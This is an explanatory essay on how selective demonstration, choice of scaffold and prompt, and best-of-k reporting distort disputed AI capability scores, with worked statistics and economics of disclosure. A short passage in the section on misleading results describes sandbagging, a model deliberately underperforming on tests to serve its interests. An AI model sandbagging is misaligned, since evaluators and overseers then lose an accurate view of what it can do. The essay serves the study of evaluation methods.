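# Selective Demonstration and Motivated Elicitation in Disputes over AI Capabilities

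## What parties disagree about when they disagree about a capability

Selective demonstration and motivated elicitation are two ways someone with a stake in the answer can make an AI model appear more or less capable. Selective demonstration is showing only the runs, tasks or test set-ups that support one's own side. Motivated elicitation is putting more or less effort into drawing an ability out of a model, depending on the result one wants. Both work because testing a model requires choosing the wording of the instructions, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and different defensible choices can yield very different scores.

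A dispute in July 2026 concerned the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) introduced in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal by acting. On the leaderboard for one of these games, no leading model had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the same game when run with different software. The foundation's software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead of cutting it. Over the whole public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, on a scale that compares the model's number of actions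 with a human baseline. Someone who said the model gets stuck at level one and someone who said it finishes the game were both describing real runs.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported the reply of François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, but ruled out software written for the benchmark. The foundation now publishes results with and without those general-purpose settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that later OpenAI model's best score as 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

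### What a tester chooses

In the narrow sense, a language model is a mathematical function with fixed parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. The prompt is the text the model receives, including any standing instructions the user never sees. Sampling temperature sets how random the choice of the next token is. At zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, and higher settings make repeated runs differ more. Tools are outside programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A scaffold (ARC Prize and OpenAI say "harness") is the software around a model that lets it take many steps, use tools and manage its own notes. A tester may also allow repeated attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds; pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Fine-tuning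 is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's parameters.

The configuration is the full set of these choices, together with the model version, the budget and the scoring rule. Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists techniques including better prompts, tools, scaffolds, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one set-up and under the best set-up known.

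The line between a model and its configuration is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin count only the parameters and architecture as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. They add that a feature testers hold fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. This is close to what OpenAI and ARC Prize were arguing about. OpenAI trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so from its perspective a test without retained reasoning examines something none of its customers use. ARC Prize wanted one minimal interface for every company's model, which meant leaving such features out.

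### Four claims in the same words

"The model can do X" may mean that it has done X once, does X reliably, does X in ordinary use, or would do X under the best elicitation. Much of the disagreement about capabilities comes from one side proving one of these claims while the other side denies a different one.

To show that a model has done X once, a party needs the record of a single run and reason to believe that the answer was not in the training data and that no person supplied the hard part. Sometimes one success is enough. OpenAI lists the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, among those that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved, and a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, however, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at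 random. It has some chance of producing any given answer, but hardly anyone would say it has the corresponding ability.

Establishing reliability requires many attempts at many tasks, and someone must decide what success rate is high enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks into those where the model's probability of success is practically zero, those where it exceeds a chosen threshold, and those in between. The threshold is a free parameter, so a party that may set it after seeing the results can move a task from "can" to "cannot".

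Which of two models looks better also depends on whether one measures occasional or dependable success. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put each benchmark question to more than twenty models in several wordings with the same meaning. For each question, they calculated A, the share of wordings that a model answered correctly. The chance of at least one success over k wordings is then 1 − (1 − A)^k, and the chance of success on all of them is A^k. Suppose that one model always answers half the questions correctly and never the other half, while a second answers every question correctly half the time. Both average 50%. Over five wordings, the second model succeeds at least once on about 97% of questions and every time on about 3%, while the first stays at 50% on both measures. Real models differ less starkly, but the two measures still ranked the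 models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs with nearly equal averages.

Testing a claim about ordinary use requires the settings customers get and the kinds of tasks they bring. The result can differ from the model's underlying ability in either direction. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every instance of a type of harmful output. The product would lack the ability to produce that output, although the model inside it would still have it. A model that has memorised every question it will be asked in a particular job can do that job well without having a comparable general ability.

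The last of the four claims, about the best elicitation, requires a search through configurations, which can find much higher scores. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with Symbolica's own scaffold, in an unverified run, against 0.25% without it. Safety testers care most about this claim, because a malicious user can also build a scaffold.

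ARC Prize's standard condition doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It is a legitimate way to compare models under controlled conditions, but a poor basis for saying what any one of them cannot do. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes the same distinction for tests of AI agents. It says a standardised scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing the limits of current ability requires the leading products. Harding and Sharadin hold that even a fair comparison should give each model the conditions that suit it best, since the same conditions may hamper one model more than another. However, Epoch AI notes that tuning a scaffold for each model risks fitting the scaffold to the test.

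### "Can" as "would, if it tried"

Under a long-standing philosophical analysis, a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. On their account, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across many examples of the task, when it tries to do X. By "trying" they mean that the model's output is best explained as directed at X, and they do not assume that a model has intentions.

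They also offer a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and should stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the prompt had instead told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would be right but would not change with the numbers. The clause about trying therefore excludes successes that come from memorised answers or from a prompt that gives the answer away, as well as failures in which the model was doing something else, such as refusing.

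The account has difficulties, some of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. Behaviour alone may not settle what an output was directed at. And if training removed every tendency to attempt some harmful task, "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true of a model that nobody could ever get to try. For this case they point to an amendment requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model. A more practical worry, in disputes between interested parties, is that testers following the procedure discard the outputs on which the model did not try, and a tester who wants a high score has a motive to discard failures. Harding and Sharadin ask for a test of trying that is preregistered, or put on public record before the results exist, and they warn that a finding is weaker when few attempts remain after the sorting.

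### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

By this definition, a model can do X if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions. One success, with memorised answers and human help ruled out, proves that the model has done X, and dependable success under a single configuration proves that it can do X under good elicitation. Denying the capability means claiming that no set of conditions would work, which no number of failures can prove because nobody can try every set. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in games run under the official software were real, but they left open whether changing two settings would change the outcome.

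Individual failures can also be uninformative for more mundane reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions ambiguous wording, accidental instability in the output and errors in the program that extracts the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis. Faghih and colleagues are similarly careful with the label "absent". They apply it to questions that a model failed in every wording they tested, and do not extend it to untested wordings.

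This matters for safety policy because a developer's case for release may rest on a negative evaluation result. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind such evaluations and argues that developers often cannot currently justify these assumptions. Even a sound negative result can become outdated. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that scaffolds and training methods may improve after a model's release, and that no developer can imitate the whole research community that will work on an openly released model. It recommends forecasting those improvements and repeating the tests as conditions change.

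Failed attempts are still evidence. A tester who has tried several scaffolds, fine-tuned the model and spent heavily has better grounds for saying "it cannot" than one who typed a single question. Failures can also support the narrower claim that nobody got it to work by a given date with a given budget and set of techniques. The asymmetry between successes and failures reverses when the claim is about reliability. If a hospital needs software that is right every time, one failure refutes the claim that it is, while one success is almost no evidence for it.

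It can also be hard to prove that a model has a capability. Developers often keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer memorisation from the model's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard causal reasoning dataset. Its high scores on that dataset were therefore weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

### Four ways for a result to mislead

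In selective demonstration, whoever publishes the results chooses which runs to show. The runs may be sound, but the audience sees only some of them. The selection is usually deliberate, though someone who posts a striking failure after a single try may not think of it as selection.

In motivated elicitation, the tester makes the choice earlier, during the testing, and need not be dishonest. OpenAI writes that it looked into the ARC-AGI-3 runs because it found the low scores puzzling. It had good reason to do so, and it found a real problem. But a company seldom looks as hard for faults that have made its score too high. If every party examines only the results it dislikes, the published record will lean towards their interests even though each correction is valid.

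Under-elicitation means that a test used too little effort or access to bring out what the model can do, whatever the tester's motive. It is often accidental. Epoch AI relays a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on one benchmark through MiniMax's own programming interface than through the generic one that many testers use for convenience. A tester who chose the generic interface would have unintentionally understated what the model can do.

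Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model or its developer chooses it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes the model's version as strategically underrepresenting its abilities when doing so may serve its interests. Experimenters have produced this behaviour by giving models suitable instructions. According to Harding and Sharadin, a sandbagging model is not trying, so its failures are not evidence that it lacks the ability. A tester who does not suspect sandbagging will still treat those failures as evidence of inability.

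### Who gains from which answer

The table lists the incentives that follow from each party's position. An incentive is a reason to ask for the full configuration, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

| Party | Setting | Answer that helps | Choice that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Selling to customers or investors | "It can" | Best configuration, many attempts |
| The same developer | Facing a safety threshold that would bring costly safeguards or delay | "It cannot" | Plain prompts, few tools, a small budget |
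| Rival developer | Competing for the same customers | "Ours can, theirs cannot" | Own model tuned, the other in a generic scaffold |
| Scaffold seller | Selling to users of other firms' models | "It can, with our software" | A bare model as the baseline |
| Critic of exaggerated claims | Addressing the public | "It cannot" | Striking single failures |
| Critic who fears misuse | Addressing legislators | "It can" | Single successes under strong elicitation |
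| Litigant alleging harm | In court | "It can, and users will meet it" | Prompts that produce the harmful output |
| Defendant in the same case | In court | "Not in ordinary use" | Typical prompts, filters switched on |
| Government | Promoting its own industry, or arguing for new controls | Depends on the policy | Which models and which risks to test |
| Evaluator | Seeking funds, access to models and attention | Depends on the funder and the test | Which configuration counts as official |

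Commercial rivalry was part of the setting in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the ARC-AGI-3 record with 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) five days before OpenAI published its score of 38.3%. The Decoder compared the two scores, although OpenAI's came from the public games and ARC Prize uses a separate, semi-private set for its verified leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8% on that leaderboard. The rise to 38.3% is about threefold from the 13.3% on the same public games, but appears fivefold when measured from the leaderboard score.

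Evaluators have interests too. The ARC Prize Foundation takes donations from AI laboratories whose models it tests. Its policy is to disclose its donors, give them no say over methods or timing, and keep staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory out of decisions about that laboratory's results. Those rules deal with money, but they do less about the subtler interest any benchmark's maker has in having a test that leading models have not yet mastered.

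The same party can want a model to look capable to one audience and limited to another. A developer may tell customers that its model does expert work in computer security and tell a regulator that the model's skill in that field is below a dangerous level. Both claims can be true if the first is about success on some tasks and the second is about reliable success on harder ones, but the developer has reason to try harder to elicit the capability for customers than for the regulator. Governments are in a similar position. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. An official defending the existing lead would welcome that finding, while one asking for tighter export controls might prefer a smaller gap.

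## How selecting runs, settings and results changes a reported score

The arithmetic that Faghih and colleagues applied to rewordings of a question also works for repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k.

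These formulas show how easily a party can get the result it wants by choosing which runs to publish. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, someone who wants to film it succeeding has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. If another model solves the task 90% of the time, someone who wants to film it failing has an 88% chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts. An audience that saw only those two clips would probably think the first model was better.

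A streak of successes is better evidence than a single run, but weaker than it looks. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row 43% of the time, so a company that records three sessions of eight attempts each has an 82% chance of getting at least one without a mistake. A model that succeeds half the time would need about 256 sessions, on average, to produce a flawless one. A flawless session is therefore evidence against the model being mediocre, but it does little to distinguish a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that almost never fails.

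A run of failures also doesn't rule out a low but nonzero success rate. A model that succeeds on 5.8% of attempts would still fail 50 times in a row about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, n failures and no successes are compatible with any success rate up to about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced a set of programming problems called HumanEval, gives real values of p for three of the problems. A single program written by the model Codex-12B passed the tests for these problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten independent attempts would raise these chances to nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, and a hundred attempts would raise the chance on the hardest of the three to 39%.

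Drawing only k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. The paper draws n = 200 programs per problem, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain at least one correct program. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With 4 correct programs out of 200, pass@50 is 69%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 64%, and its estimates are too low on average. Readers can calculate the result for any k up to n if a party publishes n and c, but not if it publishes only "solved".

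The measure also assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer, which HumanEval does with automatic tests. In a demonstration, the presenter picks out the good run, but a customer without such a test would have to find it among fifty runs.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas overstate the effect of selection when attempts share a cause of success or failure. At a sampling temperature of zero, for example, fifty runs of the same prompt are close to one run repeated fifty times. Or suppose that in one case out of ten the set-up suits the task and the model succeeds 20% of the time, and in the other nine it never succeeds. The average success rate is 2%, but fifty attempts with one set-up produce at least one success only about 10% of the time, compared with 64% for fifty independent attempts with a 2% chance each.

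Something similar happens with high averages. If a model averages 90% because it is always right under nine set-ups out of ten and always wrong under the tenth, then eight attempts under a single set-up chosen at random will all succeed 90% of the time, and twenty attempts will include a failure only 10% of the time. In general, when the success rate varies between batches of attempts, at least one success is less likely, and unbroken success more likely, than if the rate were always the average p. For the same reason, a benchmark average should not be used in the formula for pass@k, since extra attempts do not help on tasks that the model never solves.

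A determined party can get round this by changing the wording or settings between attempts. Someone who reads each failure and corrects the prompt may do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts have a higher p than earlier ones.

### The best of several set-ups

Selecting among configurations changes overall scores as well as single runs. Suppose a model's true score on a 100-question test is 50%. The standard error, or typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A tester tries ten equally good configurations, each on 100 fresh questions, and publishes the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score averages about 58%. The worst averages about 42%. A company that reported the best of ten for its own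 model and the worst of ten for an equally good rival would show an average lead of about 15 points.

| Equally good set-ups tried | Average best score, 100 questions | Average best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 30 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

The first few set-ups produce most of the gain, so a tester can benefit from luck after trying only a few. Longer tests reduce the inflation, but with ten times as many questions about a third of it remains.

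Testers usually run every set-up on the same questions, which shrinks the spread of scores. Part of the 5-point error comes from the draw of questions, since a test may contain more easy ones than usual, and the rest comes from chance in the model's answers. When all ten set-ups use the same questions, an easy draw raises all ten scores together and doesn't widen the gap between the best and worst. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. The standard error from chance in the answers is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, and the best and worst of ten scores average about 55% and 45%. If the model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, ten equivalent set-ups all score exactly 50%.

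Real set-ups are seldom equivalent, however, and the differences between them widen the spread of scores again. Experiments on wording and answer format have measured how large these differences are. If the set-ups' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and chance adds another 3, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the best of ten again averages about 58%. This time, 16/25 of the winner's 7.7-point lead is real, so if the tester ran the winning set-up again, about 4.9 points would remain on average and 2.8 would disappear. Finding the 4.9 points is ordinary elicitation, and reporting them is legitimate. The other 2.8 points are luck, and the winning score alone does not show how much of the lead is real and how much is luck.

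*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes the same effect in auctions. A bidder who overestimates the value of the goods is more likely to win, so winning is a reason to lower the estimate.

Choosing which results to publish has much the same effect as choosing set-ups. Suppose two companies have equally good models, which take the same 20 different tests, and each score has an independent error of 5 points. Each model wins about ten of the tests, by nearly 6 points on average. If each company publishes only its wins, both can truthfully report beating the other on about ten tests.

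### A ceiling and a floor on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how often current models succeed at least once and how often they succeed every time. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts, in families of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with four attempts per family they succeeded at least once on every family. When success had to be consistent across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right 89% of the time.

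The gap is much wider for weaker models. Among twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, at-least-once success ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Someone who saw only the at-least-once figures would think the twelve models were practically equal.

The way the questions were chosen limits what the 86% means. Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes, a clear case of selective demonstration. They then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The figure therefore describes easy questions that models are prone to get wrong, and easy questions in general would probably give a higher one. The selection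 affects the comparison between ceiling and floor less, because both come from the same questions. Unlike the posts, the exam also counts successes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a critic looking for embarrassing failures would have reason to use pictures.

### What an audience can infer from silence

An audience that knows a party is choosing what to show can allow for it. Under certain conditions, this makes concealment useless. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer reasons that a seller with seven would have promised seven, and concludes that there are exactly six. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box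 is empty. Because buyers assume the worst when the seller is vague, the seller does best to state the true number.

The same reasoning applies to test scores. Suppose that developers' scores on some test range evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers at first assume a developer who publishes nothing scored the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then publishes. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers who scored zero have no reason to publish.

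Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that makes the buyer think less of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so he can overrate some products only if he underrates others. Because no product is underrated, the buyer can't be overrating any, and the salesman hides nothing that matters to the purchase.

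Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only k of the salesman's N facts. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning), the salesman reports the k most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Readers of a model's launch announcement can reason similarly when there is a standard list of benchmarks. If a company reports results on five of twenty benchmarks, its results on the other fifteen probably compare no better with rivals' than the weakest of the five.

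The argument holds only under demanding conditions. Reports must be truthful and easy to check, and communication must cost nothing. The audience must know that the party has the information. Milgrom points out that his main model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The audience must also know which answer the party wants. If a developer says nothing about a test of hacking skill, a customer might infer a low score and a regulator a high one, so a developer with both audiences may have reason to say nothing to either.

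Unravelling also stops early when silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose that half the developers in the example never ran the test and cannot prove that they did not. The silent developers then include some with untested models, whose scores would average 50, and some who are hiding a result. In equilibrium, readers assume that a silent developer's model would score 41, and every developer who scored below 41 keeps quiet. The average over all silent developers is then 41, so nobody has a reason to change. The worst results stay hidden, and readers overrate the models that produced them, even though their estimate is right on average across all silent developers.

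### When selected data are better than random data

Unravelling concerns whether a party will hide results. A separate question is how much an audience can learn from evidence it knows to be the best of a batch. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2021, compares an evaluator who sees one random observation with one who sees the highest of k observations and knows k. Each observation is the true value plus random noise. Selection makes favourable results more common, so each one is weaker evidence, and a sensible evaluator requires a higher result to be convinced. The evaluator benefits from selection only if it makes good and bad cases easier to tell apart.

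The answer depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise, selection helps the evaluator. The model with a 5-point standard error shows why. The best of ten independent scores is about 7.7 points too high on average, but it varies by only 2.9 points around that average, because the top of a bell curve falls away steeply and the highest of ten draws tends to land in a narrow range. A reader who knows that there were ten set-ups can subtract 7.7 and obtain an estimate with an error of 2.9 points, which is better than the 5 points from one honest score. (The average of all ten would be better still, at 1.6.)

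Exponential noise has a long upper tail, so the highest draw is often an outlier and selection makes the evidence worse. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case between noise for which selection helps and noise for which it hurts. Taking the best of k draws shifts Gumbel noise upwards by log k without changing its shape, so the evaluator can subtract the shift and the evidence is exactly as accurate as before. In general, let F(ε) be the probability that the noise is at most ε. A larger k makes a single selected observation more accurate if and only if −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards, and less accurate if and only if that logarithm curves upwards.

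Selection does not always benefit the party doing it. In a worked example with normal noise, Di Tillio and colleagues find that a researcher gains from selection when the evaluator leans towards rejection and loses when the evaluator leans towards acceptance, since better information then mostly exposes bad cases. With Gumbel noise and an evaluator who correctly anticipates the selection, the researcher gains nothing and has wasted the extra attempts. An evaluator may even prefer to tolerate selection if the researcher would otherwise produce no evidence.

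Benchmark scores averaged over many questions have roughly normal noise, so the theory implies that the best of several runs is more informative than a random one. The theory does not cover single runs that either pass or fail because, as Di Tillio and colleagues note, such two-valued noise violates its assumptions. Direct calculation shows that selecting the best of these runs can make the result more or less informative, depending on the question. Suppose the reader wants to know whether a model can never solve a task or solves it 2% of the time. One random run is nearly useless, but a model with a 2% success rate will succeed at least once in 200 runs about 98% of the time, so knowing whether any run succeeded nearly answers the question. If the reader instead wants to know whether the model succeeds 2% or 50% of the time, the best of 200 runs will almost certainly be a success either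 way, and the reader learns almost nothing from it.

### When the audience cannot count the attempts

All of these corrections depend on k. Suppose again that a reader sees a video of one success and wants to know whether the model solves the task 50% or 2% of the time. The video doesn't show how many attempts were made. If there was one attempt, a success is 25 times as likely at the 50% rate as at the 2% rate. If the party made ten attempts and showed the best, the ratio is 5.5. With fifty attempts it is 1.6, and with 200 it is practically 1.

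On the 100-question test, with fresh questions for each set-up, a published score of 60% could be an honest estimate, the best of ten results from a model whose true score is about 52%, or the best of a hundred from a model whose true score is about 47%. A reader who does not know which it is faces an uncertainty of 12 or 13 points from selection alone, more than twice the standard error that a careful publication would report.

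Di Tillio and colleagues examine a mild version of this problem. Not knowing k tends to hurt the evaluator, and with Gumbel noise it always does, but a little uncertainty does little damage. With normal noise and an equal chance that k is one or two, the evaluator often still does better with the selected observation than with a random one, except when strongly inclined to accept from the start. Selected evidence can therefore still be useful when k is uncertain. But with language models, the range of possible values for k is unusually wide because an extra run can cost so little. Where each run is expensive, a reader who knows the price and the party's budget can at least set an upper limit on k.

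Scepticism does not force a developer to reveal the number of runs either. A seller of apples who reveals the contents has nothing left to hide, but a developer who reveals seven failures and three successes has proved only that those ten runs took place. There may have been forty more. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models a sender who can prove each result but cannot prove that there are no others. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender can drop any part of a dataset and the receiver does not know how large it was. A weak model's results can therefore be made to look like an excellent model's. Ten successes and no failures may be the complete record of an excellent model, or what remains of 500 runs of a model that succeeds 2% of the time.

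*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "naive belief" for what a receiver would conclude if they assumed the sender had disclosed every experiment. A sender who hides some experiments hopes the receiver will make this mistake. A reader who always assumes an unlimited number of hidden attempts avoids being fooled, but also disregards the evidence of an honest developer who ran the test once. That developer cannot prove afterwards that there was only one run, unless a preregistered plan fixed the number of runs or somebody else was counting them.

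## Experiments on wording, answer format and sampling settings

A party gains more by choosing among set-ups when the scores they produce are further apart. Researchers have measured these differences for the choices that are easiest to change: the wording and layout of the prompt, the rule for reading off the answer, and the sampling temperature.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, keeping the instructions and worked examples the same. Their program generated formats that an ordinary user might choose, varying features such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after the word "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mostly with open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The gap between the best and worst format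 had a median of 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points. In a search of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of less than $10 per task. The program divides its search evenly between looking for the best format and looking for the worst. Sclar and colleagues wrote it to help testers report a range, but a partisan tester could use it just as easily to find the format that best supports their side and report only that result.

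Prompt format also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt did not make the comparison neutral.

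Rewording had similar effects in models of that period. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier work, including a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the rankings. In another experiment it cites, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

### How scoring exaggerates the effect

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes in wording barely affected model rankings. They ran eleven open models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. The rankings hardly changed when they removed the subject's name from the instructions or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". Replacing the worked examples with trivial ones, or with examples from other subjects, also had little effect.

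Changing the order of the options on a multiple-choice test, the symbols that label them or the scoring method changed models' rankings by up to eight places. Llama-2-7B scored 66% when the correct answer was always A and 23% when it was always D. The usual software for this test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D instead of reading a written answer, so a model's bias toward one letter can outweigh its ability to answer the question.

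Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. Where they could, they scored the answers both by conventional rules and by asking another language model whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models are ranked in the same order. On a mathematics benchmark whose conventional rules already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were steady under both methods.

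Better scoring does not remove the problem entirely. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models was still only 0.50. Human annotators who checked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks found that on 27% of the questions, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. An average score can therefore hold steady while many individual answers change, so someone who only wants to exhibit a failure has many to choose from.

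When a model acts as judge, the wording of its prompt can also affect the results. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges five versions of their instructions, which human reviewers had rated as largely equivalent. The judges ranked four models on 100 answers per task. On one set of open-ended dialogues, the ranking was the same under all five versions. When the judges assessed the correctness of answers to reading-comprehension questions, however, models changed position in 43% of the comparisons between versions, and GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third.

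Oddly, the ranking was less stable on the more objective task, even though the judges' individual verdicts were more consistent on correctness than on open-ended quality. A likely explanation is that the four models were so close in accuracy that a few changed verdicts out of 100 could reorder them.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Changing the wording of the prompt mostly has little effect on recent models' scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and a third told it to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and the other large models'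 scores all varied by less than a point. Scores that high leave little room for change, but the scores of two small models, at around 60%, also varied by no more than 1.5 points. Switching off the reasoning had a larger effect, lowering leading models' scores by up to 8 points.

The perfect score in Ku's title came from a separate test of 77 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly with the plain prompt, but missed one with the instructor prompt and three with the single-letter prompt. DeepSeek-R1 missed one with the plain prompt and none with the other two. Three of the 24 combinations of model and prompt were therefore perfect. This is not surprising, because a model with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 77 right about one time in five. Ku reports every combination, whereas a developer could have published only its own model's perfect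 run. One small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% on this test under the three prompts, but the difference disappeared on the longer test.

Epoch AI found that four software libraries testers use for GPQA-Diamond have four different prompt templates and default temperatures from 0 to 1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with various prompts and temperatures. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the standard error is about 3 points. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept to one implementation. The range is therefore poor evidence that the prompts themselves matter, but a partisan tester could still report whichever score best suited their case.

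Prompts that change how a model works on a problem have larger effects. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. The baseline was the standard prompt in HELM, a benchmarking framework developed at Stanford University. The other four methods were the same instruction in a structured layout, a request to reason step by step, and two programs that search for helpful worked examples. One of the programs also rewrites the instructions, and neither had access to the test questions during its search.

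| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
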